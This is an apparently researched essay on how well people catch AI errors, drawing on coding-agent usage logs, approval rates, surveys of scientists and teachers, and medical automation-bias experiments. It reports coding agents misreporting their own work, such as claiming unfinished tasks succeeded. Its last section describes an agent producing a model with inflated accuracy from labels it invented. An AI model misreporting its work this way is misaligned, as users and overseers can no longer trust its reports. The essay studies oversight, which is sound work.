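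Complaints in the logs are also an unreliable count of errors. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 22.6 percent of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success when the task wasn't finished. The search could find a false report only if the developer challenged it. A biologist who believes a false report leaves no objection in the log, so the people with the largest competence gaps may appear to have the fewest problems.

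Anthropic's study is good evidence that people outside software can use a coding agent to get results that satisfy them, but it provides little evidence about what share of errors they catch.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approvals seem to be a more direct record of supervision. Coding agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and the software records the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Users can also turn the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off.

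A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since the 3 percent of commands they reject could be exactly the harmful ones. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval, which is more informative. Users can compare a plan with what they want, but a command may require technical knowledge or seem too routine to read. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

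To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which looks more like fading attention than missing knowledge. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

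Approval habits also change as people get used to an agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* puts the figure at more than 40 percent for people with at least 750 sessions. According to the same summary, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. That could be a sensible way to supervise if errors leave signs, but it would miss silent errors.

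Even people who check carefully may check only part of the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

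For many of these developers, the code is the core task and the agent's requests are interruptions, so the finding fits the idea that people attend to core work first. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since many actions are familiar and low-risk. But 21 percent of developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look. These habits are self-reported, not taken from logs.

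Scrutiny may decline in core work too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while average comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less if the AI agents had improved.

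An approval may not mean that a person inspected the work. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, one engineer described having AI agents read a proposed change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and made the decision, but could miss any problem the agents had missed. The platform recorded only the approval, which would look the same whether the engineer had read every line or none. Usage records are therefore a good measure of how much unfamiliar work people give to AI, but they don't measure well how carefully people supervise it.

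## Surveys: how professionals say they check AI output

Usage records don't show checks that professionals make outside the AI tool, such as comparing a chart with last year's data or showing it to a colleague. Researchers can ask about these checks in surveys, but the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

The most detailed survey of this kind covers researchers who write code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from July and August 2025, mostly from people at US universities. Each person described one recent programming task they had used AI for and explained how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The paper sorts the answers into categories and sets aside 21 accounts that fitted none.

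For many respondents, code is a means to answer a scientific question, so the task was often peripheral. But half programmed every day, and the median respondent had six years of experience. The survey excluded people who never program in their research, so the biologist from the opening example would probably not have qualified. Most respondents were better able to check a script than she is.

| How people judged the output | Share of 506 accounts |
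|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite (a set of repeatable checks) | 2.8% |
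| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some people mentioned several checks. They are also minimums, since O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the person mentioned it. If someone wrote only that they had looked at the chart, the researchers did not count that as running the code, even though the code had to run to produce the chart. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite.

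About a third of respondents said they regularly used code review in their programming, and 29 percent said they regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Far fewer mentioned either when describing how they used AI. They may skip these steps when AI writes the code, but many of the tasks may have been too small to need them.

### Why code that runs may still be wrong

When a script runs without an error message, the computer was able to carry out its instructions, but the instructions may still be wrong. The biologist's script ran without errors but used the wrong baseline. If a data file uses 999 to mark missing measurements, a script that averages the column will also run, but the result may be far too high.

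A successful run is stronger evidence for some tasks than for others. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, or repairing code that doesn't work, running the code was the only check the person mentioned. That may be enough if the AI replaced a missing bracket. But an AI could also make the code run by deleting the rows of data that caused the error. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts which kind of repair people had accepted.

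People who asked for charts usually checked them by eye, and one called the result "literally visually validated". O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may be the right check for a cosmetic change, since a user who wanted thicker lines can see whether they are thicker. Looking is a weaker check when the script also filters or regroups the data before plotting them, as the biologist's reversed chart shows. Respondents were still more confident about evaluating charts than other output, with average ratings of 4.32 and 4.07 out of 5.

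O'Brien and colleagues think a check's formality matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Hand calculations, trusted earlier results and colleagues' opinions provide such evidence, but few accounts included any of them. Running the code and asking the same AI to explain it both stay within the exchange.

Some outside checks can be done by someone who can't read code. One respondent made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the script on them. Another did not fully understand the mathematics of a function they used, but confirmed that it returned the expected results on a set of test cases.

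### Experience and confidence

More experienced programmers did not report noticeably different checks, and the number of checks people mentioned had almost no linear correlation with their years of programming (r = −0.03).

This does not rule out a competence gap, because two people can do the same check and find different errors. A bioinformatician and a beginner may both write that they looked at the output, even if only the bioinformatician noticed which group was the baseline. The survey provides some evidence about how people inspect the work, but it does not measure *d*, the chance in the earlier model that an inspection catches an error. Years of programming are also an imperfect measure of task-relevant expertise.

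Confidence did vary with experience. Respondents rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. More experienced respondents were more confident in both of their own abilities, but no more or less confident in the AI. Those with less than about four years' experience tended to rate the AI above themselves, while those with more tended to rate themselves above the AI. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use AI for work they could not do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time.

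However, people's confidence in evaluating the output had no detectable relationship with the type or number of checks they reported. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). Those two ratings were unrelated to each other, so the pattern isn't simply due to some people rating everything highly.

Trust in the tool may be partly replacing verification. Or the written answers may have left out so many checks that a real relationship disappeared. Either way, a manager who hears that someone is confident in their review should still ask what they did.

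O'Brien and colleagues adapted their confidence questions from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers whose reasons for not checking appear in the first section. The workers described 936 uses of AI and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them.

People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. With each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale, the odds that someone reported critical thinking fell by about half, after accounting for the type of task and characteristics of the worker. If someone with a rating of 3 had an even chance of reporting it, a similar person with a rating of 4 would have about a one-in-three chance. The odds rose by about 30 percent with each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and by about 36 percent with each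 extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

Workers with less confidence in themselves did not report more critical thinking, which is evidence against the idea that people are more careful with unfamiliar work. Some participants who doubted their own ability, for instance to write a legal letter, accepted the AI's version by default.

Lee and colleagues measured people's confidence, which can differ from their skill, and the results don't establish causation. They also defined critical thinking broadly, to include setting goals and rewriting prompts as well as checking the answer. A worker who spent ten minutes improving a prompt and then pasted in the result without reading it could truthfully have reported thinking critically.

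### Tasks that seem too minor to check

Some participants in Lee and colleagues' survey described work they considered too minor for critical thinking. One used an AI-generated image only as a visual reference and saw no need to correct it. Others mentioned social media posts and summaries of meeting minutes. These answers are the most direct survey evidence for an attention gap in peripheral work, because the workers gave the task's minor role as their reason for not looking closely.

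That is sometimes sensible. A reference image that nobody else sees can do little harm. A meeting summary is riskier, since colleagues may act on a decision it records wrongly.

People did respond to stakes they were aware of. For 116 participants, possible bad outcomes were a reason to think critically. One of them double-checked a pharmacist's training record because an error might lead to suspension. This fits the effect of higher pay in the maze experiments. With peripheral work, however, the person may not know what depends on it. Lee and colleagues add that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may get too little practice to do it well.

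Trust was a more common reason than triviality, and 83 participants mentioned it. Some had seen the AI do well on similar tasks, while others believed its information was always true. One marketing worker left verification to another part of the team, which can work well if the team knows that nobody has checked the text yet.

Attention can also fade during a single project. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents admitted to reading the code less and simply running it more as they spent longer on it and it grew more complicated.

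### Delegating what is easy to check

People can avoid some of these problems by giving AI only the work they can check. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many interviewees said they preferred to delegate tasks that took much less effort to check than to do. More than half of the survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude, although they may have understood that phrase differently.

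Staff also delegated tasks that they knew little about but expected to be simple. This is riskier, because judging whether a task is simple takes some knowledge of the field. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would recognise. A less experienced colleague might have thought the problem was simple and the solution excellent.

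Another engineer said they give Claude firm directions on familiar work but often ask it "to be the expert" on unfamiliar work. Asking for options and things to research is a reasonable way to begin, but the engineer then has to choose between the options and may not know enough to notice if the best one is missing.

Teachers make similar choices. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or more extensive help with them, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. Farooq and colleagues argue that teachers delegate work when they can apply a standard from outside the AI, such as a textbook or marking guide, that defines a correct result.

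One teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests because he could compare each question with the book. Several government-school teachers could have checked AI's quiz marking against their answer keys, but they refused to let it mark quizzes because their students expected to see the teacher's own effort.

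A textbook also helps only if the teacher understands it and has time to use it. One teacher twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. That teacher now reads the textbook before using AI. Another, who teaches classes of 50 to 70 pupils, described losing a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. This teacher expected colleagues with such a backlog to stop considering whether AI was doing harm.

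The interviews show how some teachers reason about delegation, but 13 people are too few to show how common each approach is. Teachers in Pakistan may also have a clearer standard to check against than teachers elsewhere, because the country's exams follow set textbooks closely.

### Losing the skill that supervision needs

Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they no longer practise also came up among Anthropic's staff. They need programming skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by letting it write the code, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One person had stopped exploring every setting of a new tool and instead asked AI how to use it, and felt they lacked expertise as a result.

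Others were less worried. One said that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn, and another thought that lost skills would come back if they were needed. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so the interviews cannot show who is right.

One engineer's account suggests that unfamiliar work can also affect how people treat their core work. The engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for routes they didn't know and later even for their daily commute. At first, they asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they knew. Later they relied on it much more widely. If people begin this way, their early trust rests on the work they are least able to judge. An engineer who misses the errors in the SQL will remember a series of successes and may check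 the Python less carefully.

Anthropic's staff were talking about their employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. The company interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have had stronger opinions about Claude than their colleagues.

### Time spent checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Those who reported a net saving gained just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

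These scientists evidently don't accept everything the AI gives them. But the hours they spend checking don't show how many errors they catch, and an hour of checking may be more effective on some tasks than on others. With ten minutes of checking, a scientist may find most of the mistakes in a paragraph about her own field but few of those in a script. Codreanu and colleagues found from records of Google's AI model Gemini that scientists used such general-purpose models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

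Survey answers can be compared with usage records. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

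This fits the idea that people pay more attention to their core work. However, ChatGPT may also give worse answers to harder requests, and the chat doesn't show whether a scientist checked an answer against a textbook. Self-reports can be unreliable too, since one of the whole-task experiments discussed later measured a gap between people's stated and observed involvement.

The tools have also changed since the summer of 2025. Most of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool, and only 1.4 percent named Claude Code. Coding agents can now run a script, repair its errors and write tests before the user sees the result. The most common human check in the survey may add little, because the agent has already made sure the code runs. O'Brien and colleagues expect scientists will instead have to judge whether the agent chose the right tests, which could be harder for someone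 who would not know what to test.

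## Experiments on AI advice: does expertise protect against wrong suggestions?

Experiments with planted mistakes can show how many of an AI's mistakes people catch, which usage records and surveys don't. In a typical experiment, physicians judge a series of cases, such as X-rays, and see a suggested diagnosis with each one. Most of the suggestions are right, but some are deliberately wrong. The researchers then compare how often people with different levels of expertise accept the wrong ones.

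In many of these experiments, the researchers write the suggestions themselves and tell participants that they come from an AI, which gives the researchers control over when errors occur. Participants also have to answer every case and have no other tasks. The results are therefore mostly evidence about *d*, the chance in the earlier model that an inspection catches an error, and less about *v*, the chance that a busy person inspects the output at all.

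### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

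| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The very experienced group averaged over 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

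The drop from 82.3 to 45.5 percent does not isolate the effect of wrong advice, because the two figures come from different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI.

A Swedish study of ear infections does include such a comparison. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection, or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the photographs again with made-up AI probabilities, which favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the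 other three. The table shows how often participants were right about those three.

| Clinical experience | Number | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced physicians remained the most accurate, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than for any other group. They still lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the students did, about a third compared with about half.

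Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on an index of automation bias, which was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced group. For cases in which participants were right at first and then saw wrong advice, the index divides the number of times they switched to a wrong answer by the number of times they kept the right one. The most experienced physicians therefore gave up about 47 percent of their correct answers in these cases, compared with about 58 percent for students, so wrong advice misled them less often than it misled students, but still often.

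Three photographs is a small sample, and participants found them harder than the others even without AI. A physician can also practise for a decade without examining many ears. Every group improved on the 18 photographs with correct advice, where overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent.

### Radiologists and physicians from other fields

The closest comparison to core and peripheral work comes from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which studied 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. For an emergency physician, reading an X-ray is similar to a peripheral task because it supports the main job of treating the patient, though it is still much closer to their training than R code is to the biologist's.

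Each participant reviewed eight cases online. Each case included a chest X-ray, a short patient history, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, which the researchers chose at random for each person. The wrong advice included plausible findings that would support the wrong diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had prepared all of it.

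Both groups rated the wrong advice lower than the right advice on a seven-point scale, the radiologists by about one point and the other physicians by about half a point. The radiologists were also more likely to reject the wrong advice.

| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
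| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Overall, radiologists rejected about 50 percent of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 38 percent. If both groups received the same number of wrong diagnoses, the other physicians would miss about a quarter more than the radiologists. The difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 70 and 20 percent in the invented example of the biologist's claim and script.

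Rejection rates for wrong advice understate the value of expertise, because some people also reject good advice. Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 points more accurate. Combined with the rejection rates, these similar gaps imply that radiologists turned down only about 10 percent of the right diagnoses, while the others turned down about 25 percent. By this rough calculation, radiologists were about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, and the other physicians only about one and a half times as likely. A radiologist's objection was therefore much better evidence that the advice was wrong.

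Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. The experiment therefore measures whether people detect an error, not whether they can correct it. Correcting errors would probably also be harder for people with less training.

Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often, so their stated scepticism did not protect them from wrong advice. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask professionals how much they trust AI.

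Some radiologists with high overall accuracy accepted both wrong diagnoses. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted who would be susceptible to wrong suggestions. A hospital would therefore learn more about which reviewers are susceptible by testing them on planted errors than by looking at their seniority.

Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the problem was in a known blind spot, such as the area behind the heart or the top of the lungs. A physician has to know to look there, and may also need to enlarge the image or adjust its contrast. More time alone might not help someone who has never learned about these blind spots.

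The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, and the answers affected no patients, so some participants may have been less careful than at work. Many participants were early-career physicians. Participants saw the advice before they could form their own opinion, whereas physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. Gaube and colleagues think seeing the advice first may encourage people to search for evidence that fits it.

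### Explanations and the physicians they help

If a physician doesn't know where to look, an AI system could point to the relevant part of the image. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, with 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians. They used the same X-rays as in the first experiment, but all the advice was correct. In half the cases, arrows marked the area that supported the diagnosis.

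The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, less than the other physicians partly because they had less room to improve, and their gain could be due to chance. When the internal and emergency physicians had arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, they were right 86.8 percent of the time, close to the 88.0 percent for radiologists who had no arrows and believed the advice came from a person.

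Because all the advice was correct, the researchers scored a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who simply trusted the arrows would receive the same score as one who understood the X-ray better, so the results do not show that an explanation can largely replace missing expertise. Gaube and colleagues did not test arrows that supported a wrong diagnosis, but they expected that their participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, as in the earlier experiment.

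*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied the wrong advice.

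The biologist is probably more like the laypeople than like an emergency physician, since she has no training in the subject of the explanation. If the agent explains that it compared the two groups with a standard method, the explanation may reassure her without revealing that the baseline is wrong. The highlighted path in the maze experiments worked better because anyone could see it run into a wall. An explanation helps people catch an error if it makes the error visible to someone with their knowledge.

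### Experts who follow the AI more

In two experiments, experts seemed to be more influenced by automated advice than novices were. In the first, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had certified airport security screeners and students look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags (*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*). Half of each group could use an automated aid that flagged possible weapons. Screeners agreed with 76 percent of its alarms and students with 58 percent. When the aid found no weapon, screeners agreed 96 percent of the time and students 88 percent.

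These figures don't show that the screeners trusted the aid too much, because a screener who inspects the bag, finds the knife and agrees with the alarm also counts as following the aid. The aid was right about 75 percent of the time when it raised an alarm and every time it reported no weapon, so the screeners' rates of agreement were close to its reliability. Students may have agreed less often because they rejected correct alarms. Screeners were also much better than students at telling which bags held weapons, and the aid improved only the students' performance. Agreement, like the approval rates in the usage records, is a poor measure of supervision unless we know which outputs were right.

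The aid never missed a weapon, however, so Chavaillaz and colleagues could not test whether screeners would have found one that it failed to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They had trained for this work, so their problem was at least partly an attention gap. The missing mark made them less likely to inspect the right place.

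The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that expertise protects people. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose growths in 504 videos of colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large bowel. They watched each video twice, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI was a real system, and when it gave a clear answer, it was right about 85 percent of the time.

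Wrong advice reduced the odds of a correct diagnosis to 0.45 times their earlier level for the 10 experts, and to 0.63 times for the 11 less experienced endoscopists. If an endoscopist would have been right half the time without AI, wrong advice would lower that to about 31 percent for an expert and 39 percent for a non-expert. Experts also gained slightly less from correct advice. Reverberi and colleagues conclude that experts were less able to separate good advice from bad.

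They also suggest that the experts' errors may reflect caution more than a lack of skill. Experts were more willing to accept a false warning that a growth was an adenoma, which can develop into cancer. Missing an adenoma can be much worse for the patient than treating a harmless growth as one, so an expert may accept a doubtful warning to be safe. The scores count both mistakes equally. In terms of the earlier model, the experts may have let more errors through but chosen the ones with a smaller loss, *L*.

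Experts don't always respond to false warnings this way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 63 percent without AI to 23 percent with it, but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced readers. With so few readers, one or two people could have produced this difference.

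### Evidence across medical studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, of which 34 examined expertise. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts similarly. Six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger improvement for experts. Of ten studies that measured what clinicians did with the advice, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often and five found no clear relationship.

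Most of these results are about whether AI helps overall, not whether people catch its errors. Experts may benefit less simply because they have less room to improve. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts tend to trust AI less, so wrong advice hurts them less but correct advice also helps them less. In the ear study, however, the most experienced physicians gained about as much from correct advice as the others did.

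Only two studies in the review directly reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and one of them was the first experiment by Gaube and colleagues, so the review does not independently confirm that experiment. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which rules out the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. The ear study appeared after the search ended.

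With these studies included, most of the direct evidence suggests that expertise gives some protection. More expert participants did better when the advice was wrong in the mammogram, chest X-ray, ear and aneurysm studies, and the colonoscopy experiment is the main exception. But in most of these studies, the experts still gave many wrong answers after wrong advice.

The review's evidence on explanations is also mixed. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. Three studies found that explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong.

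### Wrong advice from language models

Only three of the 45 studies in the review used language models, and most of the rest involved medical images. A physician can compare advice about an X-ray with the image. But a chatbot's advice may combine symptoms, test results and general medical knowledge over several paragraphs, which leaves more places for a mistake.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the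 wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

All the physicians had received training about AI and were free to reject its advice, but the trial shows that this was not enough to prevent harm. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians given faulty suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

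Medical students who have not yet started hospital placements may have even more difficulty recognizing wrong AI suggestions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped students most when their own diagnoses were least accurate, but the students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful suggestions.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. Physicians could have done much better if they had recognised when its answer was better than theirs. Models have improved since then, so good advice is more common, but the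 remaining errors may be harder to notice.

### Whether the protection lasts

Even if expertise helps people catch errors, it may weaken when they rely on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) describes a study of endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, when the AI was available only on some days, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies done without it.

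The drop of about a fifth is large for such a short period, and it concerns the endoscopists' core work. It is similar to what Bainbridge feared for operators who no longer controlled their plants by hand. A change in attention may also explain the drop, since people used to a warning system may search less actively when it is off. In that case, the endoscopists could have kept their skill but used it less.

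But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning patients. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists may have had less time for them. Sánchez thinks before-and-after studies like this one justify further research but don't prove an effect. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, also told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

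In randomised trials, AI improved detection while it was in use. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A clinic could therefore benefit from AI overall while its physicians became worse at finding what the AI misses. The clinic would notice this only if it periodically tested them without AI.

### Different people or different tasks

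Most of these experiments compare juniors and seniors in the same field. The hypothesis about peripheral work is about one person supervising AI on different tasks, such as a biologist checking both a scientific claim and a script. The two comparisons can give different results. A senior radiologist may resist wrong advice about a mammogram better than a junior one, but be no better at finding a mistake in a spreadsheet.

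Seniors may also be more confident than juniors, or have more practice at disagreeing with colleagues, so the two groups differ in more than expertise. The experiments by Gaube and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing specialties, but radiologists and emergency physicians still chose different careers and work in different conditions. The experiments also did not include a second task in which the emergency physicians had more training.

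The participants are also closer to the task than many people who delegate peripheral work. Jackson and colleagues included only studies of health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge, so they excluded people like a biologist supervising code she cannot read. The gap between her and an expert could be larger than the gap between non-expert and expert physicians in these studies. Working outside her field might make her more cautious, but the laypeople who followed persuasive explanations were not cautious enough.

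A better experiment would give the same people tasks inside and outside their expertise. Biologists and bioinformaticians, for example, could each check AI-written scientific claims and AI-written scripts, with known errors in both. If biologists caught more errors in the claims and bioinformaticians caught more in the scripts, general ability or caution could not explain the whole pattern. Researchers could also set a single deadline for both tasks and record how participants divided their time. This would show whether they neglected the peripheral task or inspected it without finding the errors.

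## Experiments on whole tasks: working with AI outside one's field

In the medical experiments, someone else had framed the question, and participants only had to accept or reject a short answer. People who give an agent a whole task also decide how to describe it, how much to leave to the agent, what to inspect and when to stop. An error can enter at any of these points, and nobody tells them where to look for it.

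Ma and colleagues observed 20 employees of one large technology company doing this kind of work. The participants had 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, in which applicants had several days and no AI. Participants had to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, to help a product manager decide whether the feature was worth building.

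Before the session, participants rated their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. Ma and colleagues used these ratings to divide them into eight experts and 12 novices. The experts were all five data scientists, plus two product managers and a software engineer.

### How the trap works

The data describe how employees spend their time, such as their weekly hours of meetings and email, but not who left. The instructions pointed this out and asked participants to deal with it. An agent that receives only the instructions tends to proceed like this:

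1. It makes up a rule for who leaves. For example, it might give each employee a risk score based on their hours of meetings and email, and mark the highest scorers as having left.
2. It trains a model to predict these invented departures from the same hours of meetings and email.
3. It tests the model and reports accuracy of about 90 percent or more.

The model has only reproduced the rule from step 1. Testing it on employees the agent had set aside, normally a good safeguard, doesn't help here because the same rule produced their departures too. The accuracy would be just as high if meetings and email had nothing to do with why people leave. Deleting the risk score before training doesn't help either, because the model can reconstruct it from the hours.

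Participants needed invented departures to build a prototype, but it is a mistake to treat the model's accuracy as evidence that it can predict real ones. They could have avoided this mistake by leaving out the columns that define a departure, using earlier weeks to predict a later one, or explaining the problem in the notebook.

The flaw is easy to understand once someone explains it, but to find it, a person has to ask where the departures came from. A finished notebook with a high accuracy score gives them little reason to ask.

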